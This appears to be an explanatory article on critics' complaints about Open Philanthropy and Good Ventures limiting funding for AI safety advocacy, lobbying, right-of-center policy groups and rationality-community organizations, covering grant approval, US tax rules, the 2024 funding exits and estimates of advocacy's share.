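# Safety-community criticism of Open Philanthropy's limits on advocacy and political grantmaking

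## Who paid for AI safety work, and how grants were approved

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, known since late 2025 as Coefficient Giving, directs most of the field's charitable money. It advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. Some people in the field say it gave too little, or nothing, to campaigns for a pause in AI development, to groups that confront AI companies in public, and to policy groups on the American right.

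Both sides think AI could do enormous harm. They disagree about which remedies deserve funding and, often, about who rejected a given group's grant request.

### From recommendation to payment

Open Philanthropy's staff investigated possible grants and recommended some to a donor, who decided whether to approve them. One of several legal entities then paid. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page said in 2025 that Tuna and Moskovitz funded most of the grants and covered the organization's running costs. Their foundation, Good Ventures, was the most common payer.

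Good Ventures told grantseekers that it had no full-time staff, took no unsolicited requests, and relied on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works on global health, to find grants. In 2023 it funded $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million in other areas that interested it, which was less than 1% of the total. In practice, an AI safety group that wanted this money had to go through Open Philanthropy.

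The adviser and the donor are also less separate than the chart suggests. Tuna chairs both of the adviser's boards, one for the company that employs the grant staff and one for its research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sits on both, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Coefficient Giving announced its new name on November 18, 2025, and conceded in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Good Ventures still had no staff after the name change, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

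"Open Philanthropy refused" can describe two decisions. The staff may have judged that a proposal fell below their bar, the expected value a grant must reach before they recommend it. They may also have had no time for it that quarter, or thought another funder was a better fit. Or the staff may have liked the proposal, but Good Ventures did not want to pay for that type of work. A complaint about poor judgment applies to the staff in the first case, while a complaint about a donor's politics or worries over reputation applies to Good Ventures in the second.

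For years the distinction between adviser and donor hardly mattered, because the donor almost always said yes. It began to matter when Good Ventures withdrew from several grant areas in 2024. That November Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that outsiders can't tell why a grant was refused, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. His colleagues on catastrophic risks also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, each with their own preferences and restrictions, and had moved tens of millions of dollars from them in the previous year. He counted Good Ventures among the most flexible of the AI funders they advised. The other donors declined most of what his team sent them, though he said the target organizations often got funding anyway.

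Oliver Habryka answered him in the same thread. Habryka runs Lightcone, the organization behind the web forum LessWrong and one of the groups Good Ventures had stopped funding. He proposed that people stop saying "OP is funding X". In his view, Open Philanthropy had become a middleman between grantees and donors, and groups needed to know what Good Ventures would accept. Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase and said his own team was phasing it out.

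Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about how Open Philanthropy had approved grants. Habryka said that staff had told him, up to late 2023, that it would be extraordinary for the organization to reject a grant that most of them thought substantially better than average. Muehlhauser replied that staff had always disagreed about which grants cleared the bar and had never settled the question by majority vote. These accounts can both be true, since people may argue over borderline grants and still agree about outstanding ones, but outsiders cannot check the private conversations.

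Habryka also raised the possibility that staff who expect no donor to want a grant may never evaluate it. This would be harder to trace, because neither the adviser nor the donor would have refused anything. He also suspected that staff estimates would be less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions bearing on its reputation, because Open Philanthropy had to stay aligned with the foundation and repeated, prolonged disagreements tend to pull organizations apart. He gave no example of a grant where this happened, but the incentive is clear because Open Philanthropy's biggest donors sit on its boards.

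A group missing from the public grants database may still have received money on Open Philanthropy's advice. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) that the database generally left out grants from donors other than Good Ventures, partly to avoid taking credit for them. When Open Philanthropy changed its name, it replaced the single database with a set of featured grants for each program.

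### How much of the money it was

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made the best-known estimate of Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety funding. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which he wrote around the end of 2024, put that share above 50 percent, not counting government and industry spending. Todd had just served as a recommender in a grant round at a rival funder, so he had seen who was short of money.

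His other numbers imply a share well above that floor. He guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures avoided could reach only about 25 percent of the available philanthropic capital, which would leave Good Ventures with about three quarters. Groups it did support often got 80 percent of their budget from it. In the round he worked on, he estimated that the excluded groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than they otherwise would have. These figures are one informed person's guesses, and he described several of them as such.

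Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka said 95 percent or more. Muehlhauser said that was untrue, including for his own AI governance team. Four months later Berger reported that other funders had supplied about 15 percent of what the organization "raised or directed" in 2024, which would put Good Ventures' share below Habryka's estimate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Habryka discounted gifts that donors would have made anyway and Berger did not. Berger's figure may also count in full the Lead Exposure Action Fund, a four-year, $104 million pool for fighting lead poisoning, which does not fund AI safety. Habryka allowed that the share could be substantially lower than 95 percent in AI governance, where he had little visibility.

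There seems to be no later estimate like Todd's. The closest available figures cover all causes together. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that more than $1 billion was directed in 2025, with over $200 million of it coming from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors' share was about a fifth, up from 15 percent. It is doubtful that much of this increase reached AI, since The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that their money had gone mostly to global health.

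Todd's "more than half" may no longer have been true by the end of 2026. By then Anthropic had gone public, and its seven co-founders had said they would give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, listed the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI labs among the field's funders, alongside Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Berger expected AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Still, most of the critics' complaints date from a period when groups that Good Ventures would not fund had few other funders to turn to.

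Four of those places come up repeatedly:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn mainly finances, gave out just over $19 million in the round Todd worked on, against a target of $5 million to $15 million.
- The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes small grants, of $5,000 to $200,000 by the count of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.
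- Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs a fund of its own.
- The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, both campaigns and makes grants.

### What the law allows

US tax law restricts some of what the critics wanted, because it limits how much political work each type of nonprofit may do. A 501(c)(3), named after its section of the tax code, is an ordinary charity, and its donors can deduct their gifts. Gifts to a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organization, are not deductible. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. The table draws on a comparison chart from the IRS, the US tax agency, and on *Political Action Committees (PACs)*, a guide from the FEC, the federal election regulator.

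| | Deductible gifts | Lobbying for laws | Candidate elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | Limited | No |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Yes | Taxed so heavily that it amounts to a ban | No |
| 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Yes, if not the primary activity |
| PAC | No | Limited | Yes |

Public charities can lobby within limits. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes a spending test that they can opt into. Under this test, a charity can put toward lobbying up to 20 percent of its first $500,000 of spending and a falling percentage of each further slice, with a cap of $1 million on its total lobbying. A group spending $5 million a year could therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, either by approaching lawmakers or by urging the public to do so. A report on the dangers of AI, or a protest asking a company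 to change its conduct, would generally not count.

A 501(c)(4) faces far fewer restrictions. The IRS says it may make lobbying its primary activity, as long as the legislation relates to its purpose. A conventional PAC can give to candidates within legal limits, while a "super PAC" can accept unlimited sums from individuals and corporations but must spend them independently of the candidates it favors.

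Private foundations such as Good Ventures are among the funders most restricted in lobbying and political grantmaking. They pay an excise tax on any lobbying they do, which "generally acts as a lobbying prohibition," according to the IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*. They cannot make any grants to political organizations, according to the University of Texas' *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities*.

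A foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) only if it exercises expenditure responsibility. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* lists the steps. Before paying, the foundation looks into the grantee's history and management. An officer of the grantee signs a commitment to repay any money not spent on the grant's purpose, report every year and make its books available. The foundation then reports the grant to the IRS. A failure at any step can make the whole grant taxable.

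The paperwork is a nuisance, but a large foundation can manage it. The harder obstacle is that the grantee must also promise in writing not to use the money to influence legislation or elections. A foundation can therefore pay for a 501(c)(4)'s research or public education, but not for the lobbying that is usually the reason for choosing that legal form. Giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, does not reliably avoid this restriction. *Expenditure Responsibility*, a primer by the law firm Adler & Colvin, notes that Congress extended the same duties to certain grants from such funds in 2006.

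But Moskovitz and Tuna had other ways to give. Coefficient Giving names four channels for the grants it recommends: the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, which is a 501(c)(4). The last two used the Open Philanthropy name before the change. None of the four is a PAC, but a wealthy individual can give directly to a super PAC.

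Money already in the foundation could not legally pay for lobbying, but the couple could have put other money into the Action Fund for that purpose if they gave up the tax deduction. They and their advisers could decide whether to do this for AI, so the law alone is a weaker defense of a refusal.

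## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024, and why

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which were specific areas of work within its larger programs. None of the reasons it gave concerned tax law. The sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, and no whole program closed. Good Ventures would also, by default, stay out of new causes in the near term, but it generally planned to increase its giving in existing areas through Open Philanthropy.

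Good Ventures notified the immediately affected grantees before the announcement, but it did not publish a list of the areas it would stop funding. Other donors therefore could not see where the funding gaps were, and applicants could not tell whether they still qualified.

Good Ventures gave roughly $579 million in 2023, and five percent of that is about $29 million. The exits were therefore small relative to its total giving, but even part of that sum was a lot for the affected fields, since the entire Survival and Flourishing Fund round that Todd worked on totaled less than $29 million. The percentages also cover only work that Good Ventures already funded, not work it would have taken on later if it had kept expanding.

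Good Ventures said it had grown too fast. It had added focus areas to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving, at which a donor spends a fortune instead of preserving it, and it said this had "stretched us too thin". Each new cause took up its leaders' time, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" on. Good Ventures apologized to the grantees, told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. It also took responsibility for the decision and said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

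Berger shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career. He apologized to grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it better. He said Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention, which would give its program staff less freedom. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes, and said Open Philanthropy would speed up its plans to advise other donors.

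For years Open Philanthropy had concentrated on finding enough outstanding grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, but now the donors' attention was scarcer than their money. Berger had hinted at this a few months earlier, when he wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved and that their views would shape some decisions that staff had recently made alone. When a forum member asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, he replied that individual staff had never had complete freedom but would face somewhat more constraints than before. He also confirmed that Good Ventures had not left it to Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits of the exits.

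### Which areas lost funding

Berger named only one area, research on digital minds, which covers whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new focus area, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The rest of the list comes from grantees, forum members and outside observers, and some entries are much better supported than others.

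There is good evidence that Good Ventures stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. A commenter from the research group Rethink Priorities reported this in the replies to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum question put to grantees. Funding for those areas had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, had agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but the other projects had no secure funding. The commenter also speculated that the group had lost significant money for research on digital sentience.

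The best-documented case in AI safety is Habryka's organization, Lightcone, which is part of the rationality community, a loose network of people who try to improve human reasoning and began worrying about AI early. In a fundraising appeal in late 2024, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, or any project involved in "rationality community building". He found it confusing exactly what Good Ventures would and wouldn't fund, and thought the people involved were still working that out.

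Lightcone lost part of its funding earlier. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023, worth $2.96 million over two years. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59 million, and the remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Habryka recalled that, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy's staff told him they had no interest in his other projects and never asked how much money those projects needed. By his account, he first heard this a year before Good Ventures' announcement. It is unclear whether the staff already knew what Good Ventures wanted.

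Todd gave a broader list around the end of 2024, and warned that the categories were his own and not the funder's. He had four:

- Many of the think tanks that lean Republican. He gave the Foundation for American Innovation as an example.
- "Post-alignment" causes, which concern what happens even if AI systems do as people intend. His examples were digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth.
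- The rationality community, in which he included LessWrong, Lightcone, the training programs SPARC and CFAR, and the research institute MIRI.
- High-school outreach, such as the program Non-Trivial, which had a $1 million funding gap.

Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser partly confirmed the entry on think tanks, writing in the lukeprog thread that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He and Habryka disagreed about how far this went. There seems to be no similar confirmation for high-school outreach.

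| Area | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it in June 2024 | Confirmed, as an area Good Ventures would not enter |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Rethink Priorities lost funding; Moskovitz discussed insects | Confirmed by a grantee, and in part by the donor |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged it | Confirmed, with a vague boundary |
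| Rationality community | Lightcone's account, Moskovitz's comments and Todd's list | Confirmed for Lightcone, inferred for the other groups |
| Macrostrategy and futurism, the study of humanity's long-run prospects | Berger named it in 2025 among areas Good Ventures would newly consider | Inferred |
| High-school outreach | Todd's list | Inferred |
| Regulation of explosive growth | Todd's list | Inferred |
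| Gene editing | One forum member's list | Unconfirmed |

Todd distinguished these categories from work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, for other reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear under the influence of an American organization. Political campaigns were legally off limits. Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring people to assess technical safety groups, and it had judged some research to be below its bar. Todd also mentioned that Open Philanthropy was not funding the Center for AI Safety and had not recently funded METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but he did not put either group in the four categories.

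The lists by Todd and the forum member of what Good Ventures had dropped include policy work on the American right as a category, but not pause campaigns or public criticism of AI companies. MIRI is a partial exception because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was already calling for a halt to AI development, but Todd listed it for its place in the rationality community. The lists are therefore not enough to show that Good Ventures shut out pause campaigns and criticism of AI companies, as some critics say it did.

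### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz explained himself at length in the replies to Berger's post. In March 2025, in a discussion under *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* (Gooen 2020), he wrote that he did not plan to take part in the forum any more, and by late April he had deleted his account. The site now lists his comments as anonymous, so they need careful attribution. Other comments there are anonymous too, as the hosts of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode with Habryka, warned their listeners. A saved copy of Moskovitz's profile keeps several of his comments under his name. For others, the evidence is that people in the thread replied to them as his or quoted them as his.

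In the comments saved under his name, Moskovitz wrote that his energy was finite, that nearly every cause area took some of it, and that he found it harder to spend where he lacked conviction. He believed in his work in national politics that year and continued it despite his anxiety about retribution. But nobody had yet convinced him to fund insect welfare ahead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, though he had thought about it for a long time. The sums were small, but the number of areas like insect welfare was growing. He admitted that he had not foreseen this while Good Ventures was expanding, and that he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

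Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money funded, whether he wanted to be or not. He did not want to see someone he loathed on a stage "only to discover I paid for the platform". He blamed the rationality community in particular for making room for such people through decoupling, the habit of judging a person's idea on one subject without regard to their views on others. He wrote that he could not choose the movement's norms but could choose whether to pay for them. Habryka replied that running a platform for discussion almost always means hosting people its creators dislike.

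Moskovitz therefore did not think delegating would solve the problem. When a forum member suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker and let it take the blame for unusual grants, he replied, in a comment that is now anonymous, that he had once proposed this himself and his team had called it naive. He cited the example of Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney. In 2019 Moskovitz and Tuna had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. People in the city still held them responsible, though Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and a public clarification helped only a little.

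Several participants summarized this as worry about "PR risk". Moskovitz objected, though he had partly caused the misunderstanding. Habryka had guessed that the couple held strong opinions about anything that hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might impose more costs on them. Moskovitz first replied that this was basically right, and added that the costs also fell on the effective altruism movement. For example, research on digital minds might lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. After others reduced his answer to reputation, he withdrew it. He explained that he had read the second half of Habryka's sentence as covering costs of every kind, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

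Moskovitz called PR risk "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said he was also short of "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which were more finite than capital. The areas he cut were somewhere at the intersection of "low conviction + highest pain potential". By this account, Good Ventures would keep funding a painful area if he strongly believed in it, and might drop a much less troublesome one if he didn't.

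The pattern of cuts fits that description better than it fits a simple fear of bad press. One forum member pointed out that most of the past year's hostile coverage of effective altruism had concerned work that Good Ventures continued to fund, above all AI risk. A donor who cared only about headlines would have cut that work first. The work on wild animals and shrimp that Good Ventures did cut had attracted little coverage, as far as forum members knew.

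Still, much of what Moskovitz wrote concerned reputation. The *Terminator* comparison and the Boudin story are both about public image. When the forum member raised the hostile coverage, Moskovitz agreed that plenty would continue and said he came from the "less is less" school of PR. Political influence, one of his scarce resources, also depends heavily on what other people think of him. Reputation was clearly one of his reasons, but he objected to critics who treated it as the only one.

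His account is harder to reconcile with the announcement. Good Ventures had told grantees that its decision did not reflect the value of their work, and Moskovitz wrote that he generally believed the dropped areas were all valuable, at least in expectation. One forum member called the talk of limited capacity a euphemism and asked why Good Ventures would not simply say it was not convinced. The insect example suggests that the forum member was half right, since Moskovitz was prepared to believe that the work had value but was not convinced enough to spend his own time defending it.

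Moskovitz and Habryka also disagreed about what attracted other donors. Moskovitz thought the movement was becoming less appealing to them, and connected this with the kinds of work he was cutting. Habryka argued that the strange questions and the people who pursued them had attracted the other large donors in the first place, naming Jaan Tallinn and two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz found that counterintuitive and said he had no good way to settle it. Both men wanted the field to have more funders, but if Habryka was right, the cuts would drive away the donors who were supposed to fill the gaps.

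### Was it a blacklist?

Habryka, who had received an email about Lightcone's position, thought "sub-causes" was the wrong word for what Good Ventures had dropped. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained one of Good Ventures' main priorities. If the foundation only wanted to fund fewer fields, a group working in one of the remaining fields should still have been eligible. He concluded that the policy was closer to "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might reach while pursuing the donor's own aims.

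He worried about what this would do to research, because people who study AI risk cannot know in advance where their arguments will lead. He said that those working on digital minds had chosen the subject because of how they expected AI to develop, and that their findings might affect technical decisions about controlling AI systems. He wanted funders to judge such work by its consistency, the accuracy of its predictions and its track record, and he thought effects on one donor's reputation were too remote to be a good standard. He asked Moskovitz either to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone helped with AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had the time.

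Habryka had some evidence that staff would have approved funding for these groups. By his account, Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing promising work in its priority areas in 2020 and used their answers to estimate how cost-effectively various programs had helped them. SPARC ranked first and LessWrong second, and both later appeared on Todd's list of exits. Habryka cited these results while fundraising, and Open Philanthropy used them as only one input among many, but they make it less likely that staff had simply judged the groups' work not good enough.

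Moskovitz answered that time was "precisely the problem". He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of earlier grants too often to trust by default. He had first tried to make finer distinctions, but his impressions when approving a grant were a poor guide to how it would turn out. He also did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. He concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", even though they would rule out some good work. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning that funding it would do more good than harm on average.

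Moskovitz thus conceded most of what Habryka had claimed about how the policy worked. Good Ventures was turning away a whole set of groups without asking whether each one helped with AI risk. Habryka thanked him for the clarification and said the announcement should have been more open about this, but that he did not consider it a lie. Moskovitz never adopted the word "blacklist" and did not accept that he was punishing people for their conclusions. He presented the rule as a way to limit what he had to answer for.

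"Blacklist" fairly describes what happened to Lightcone, which could not regain funding by doing better work. The word poorly describes the decision on insects and wild animals, which Good Ventures declined as subjects, just as every funder declines some subjects. Digital minds fall somewhere between the two, since Moskovitz had doubts about the associations the topic would create but very few about whether it mattered. He wrote that he considered digital minds within the circle of moral concern and hoped another funder would support the work.

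Moskovitz made two further concessions. Habryka, who knew many Open Philanthropy employees, had the impression that the decisions were having a "chilling effect" on them. Moskovitz accepted this, and said he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it. On the shortage of donors, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building systems to help other philanthropists give, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time and energy the field had lost.

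Habryka returned to the subject in the April 28, 2025 episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He dated the change to somewhere between mid-2023 and early 2024, when, as he saw it, Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation. His new argument was that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be good and its risk to the donor's reputation had to be obviously low at a glance. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined their invitation to record its own but sent a written response, which they read out at the end.

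His argument about communication is stronger than his argument about reputation. Berger had announced a higher bar for grants that would take up Good Ventures' attention, and Moskovitz had said that he lacked the time to look at groups one by one, so it would make sense for staff to avoid proposals that needed a long explanation. The claim about reputation drew the same objection as before. A commenter on a repost of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* argued that it oversimplified Moskovitz's reasons in a way that made him look bad, and that Moskovitz also seemed to feel morally responsible for where the money went. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings while confirming the general account, and that he was uncomfortable accepting all the implications of what he had said.

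### What reopened in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures had changed its position on several areas. It was now open to supporting digital minds work recommended by Open Philanthropy, though the two had not decided where the work would fit or whether to invite public applications. It would also consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism. It would decide on these case by case until it had clearer rules.

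Berger did not give a reason for the change. He played down its practical effect, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then and expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. The change may have made little difference to the sums involved, but it was a real change in policy. Moskovitz had used digital minds as his example of work that could give people the wrong idea about AI safety, and 16 months later his foundation was willing to fund that work.

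One possible explanation is that a funder entering the field would no longer be so alone. Moskovitz had wanted other funders to share both the expense and the work of defending unusual causes. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy had launched a "Digital Sentience Consortium" with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. The consortium offered fellowships and invited proposals for applied work.

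Berger did not mention the rationality community, high-school outreach, or invertebrate and wild animal welfare, so Good Ventures was presumably still not funding any of them. Lightcone's position in particular looks unchanged. Other funders continued to support work on digital minds. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for 2026 offered project grants and two kinds of fellowship for work on the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems. Applications closed on July 24, 2026, and it is not clear whether any of the money came from Good Ventures.

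## What counts as advocacy, and how much money reached it

Critics use the word "advocacy" for most of the work they say went unfunded, but some mean only lobbying in Congress, while others include any group that argues in public for slowing AI down. Estimates of how much AI safety money reached advocacy depend heavily on the definition.

In a 2025 forum post, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that had just closed, defined advocacy as arguing for a policy and also trying to move decision-makers toward it. Under this definition, a paper about licensing AI developers is research if it is only posted on a website, but it becomes part of advocacy when colleagues give it to congressional aides at a briefing, as the center did with the former employee's reports.

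That definition still covers several activities, which differ in their risks and in how tax law treats them.

| Kind of work | Example | Lobbying under tax law? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research | A study of how to protect AI whistleblowers | Generally no |
| Public education | A video explaining the risks of advanced AI | Generally no |
| Direct lobbying | Asking a senator's aide to support a bill | Yes |
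| Grassroots pressure | Urging voters to call Congress about a bill | Yes |
| Protest | A march asking a company to stop training a model | Generally no |
| Election spending | Ads for a candidate who favors AI regulation | No, but other rules restrict it |

Many groups do several of these activities at once. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty banning the most powerful AI systems, holds information sessions, trains volunteers to contact their representatives, and meets policymakers itself. A grant for its general costs would support all of that work, and nobody could say exactly how much of the grant paid for lobbying.

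A group's tax status also doesn't reliably show whether it does advocacy. In 2026 another forum post urged donors to support 501(c)(4)s, the nonprofits that may lobby without limit, and used the term as shorthand for advocacy groups. A commenter objected that several ordinary charities, including PauseAI US and MIRI, were advocacy groups too. The author agreed, but kept the shorthand because a group's legal form affects who else can fund it.

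Open Philanthropy itself used the word "advocacy" broadly. Its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* describes a final grant of $423,500 to the think tank for "policy research and advocacy". The grant list in its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $2.32 million to Global Shield for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". The claim that it funded no advocacy is therefore wrong, but the more serious complaint is that very little money went to lobbying, grassroots pressure and protest.

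### Four meanings of "would not fund"

A funder that turns down advocacy groups may have a rule against them, which a written exclusion would confirm and a single grant to such a group would disprove. The clearest example in the field is Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The 2025 post found that the charity's AI recommendations and its catastrophic risk fund both left out 501(c)(4)s.

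A funder may instead accept advocacy in principle but set a higher bar for it. Proving this would require the funder's ratings, to show that it refused advocacy proposals while approving research proposals it rated no higher. Outsiders do not have those records, so they rely on what people in the field say. The 2025 post says its author first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but decided after talking to people who knew the funding world that this was too strong. The author concluded that most funders were open to advocacy but demanded a very high standard, because they feared that a weak group would use up lawmakers' limited time or backfire by turning AI into a partisan issue.

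Open Philanthropy sometimes refuses a group but refers it to another donor. A payment from that donor would be evidence of the referral. The group would know where its money came from, but a critic counting grants in the public database would usually record zero.

It may also be that no good group applied. Evidence for this would include an open call that drew few credible proposals, or a funder trying to start the missing groups itself. There is a little evidence of other kinds. Several people told the 2025 post's author that the center's own mistakes explained its money troubles better than any hostility to advocacy, and others thought the real shortage was of skilled advocates. Open Philanthropy seemed open to applications from anyone who wanted to train more. But a British commenter on the 2026 post, with five or six years of lobbying experience, had seen only one or two suitable AI safety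 jobs in up to a year of looking. That is only one person's experience, but it suggests there may have been too few jobs as well as too few people.

Funders' calls for proposals do not always make clear whether they cover advocacy. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered money for research, training, general support and other projects in policy and law. General support can pay for advocacy, but the summary of the call did not mention advocacy. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund does list it. The fund's grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, which is enough to start a small group but too little to run a large one.

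An applicant can infer very little from a refusal alone about which of these explanations is right. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking expected to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", and named staff time as the main limit on growth. An advocacy group could therefore be refused only because staff time is short.

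### How the critics counted

The best-known estimate of advocacy's share comes from the 2025 post. Its author looked through the main AI safety funders' publicly listed grants and concluded, "without fully running the math", that less than 2 percent of the money went to direct advocacy. Direct advocacy here meant lobbying and similar work of the kind 501(c)(4)s do, so a broader definition would have produced a higher figure.

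The author thought the true share was almost certainly higher than 2 percent, because funders do not publish every grant and some say they may leave out political ones. The 2 percent figure also left out individual donors. Allowing for these gaps, the author was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field's funding suggested 1 to 10 percent, with a best guess of 2.5 percent. The author also guessed that the field spent about $800 million a year, 2.5 percent of which is $20 million.

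The $20 million figure is very uncertain. The author estimated total spending at between $400 million and $2 billion. Combining the low ends of both ranges gives $4 million a year for advocacy, and the high ends give $300 million. The lower half of the resulting range would support the complaint of neglect, but $300 million would not.

The total has also changed since then. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists amounts for each major funder that add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. If advocacy still received $20 million in 2026, its share would be about 1 percent. Nobody seems to have checked whether advocacy funding grew with the total. Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, but it gave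 no comparable total for policy.

The 2025 post also estimated the ratio of researchers to advocates in AI governance. The center's former director had counted three researchers for every advocate, and the author thought five to one was more realistic. Counting people avoids the problem of unpublished grants, though the ratio still depends on who counts as an advocate.

The 2026 post covered only Coefficient Giving. Its author counted 158 grants in the transformative AI fund's 2025 listings and found three for policy work. They went to the research organization RAND, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and to Training for Good for a policy fellowship. The post contrasted these with grants of $36.6 million to the technical lab Redwood Research and nearly $40 million to MATS, a research fellowship.

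The figure of three was too low. A commenter quickly named five more policy grants of over $1 million each, including ones to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative (listed by Open Philanthropy at $5.4 million), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, $3.0 million) and Global Shield ($2.3 million). The author had found policy grants by searching for the word "policy", which missed a grant with "advocacy" in its title, and conceded that this was "not the most robust methodology".

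The count of 158 was probably also too low. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 public grants, worth about $400 million, by including a second Coefficient Giving fund that covers catastrophic risks. It could not determine how many grants were unpublished.

The 2026 post's author replied that the main concern had been 501(c)(4)s, and that all the groups the commenter named were probably 501(c)(3)s. The corrected count therefore weakens the claim that Coefficient Giving neglected policy but barely affects the claim that it neglected lobbying. The public list may not settle this, since funders have the most reason to leave political grants unpublished.

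### The grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation

Critics and defenders both cite one large exception. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) that lobbies in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes ARI as "a nonprofit advocacy organization" and does not present the grant as research.

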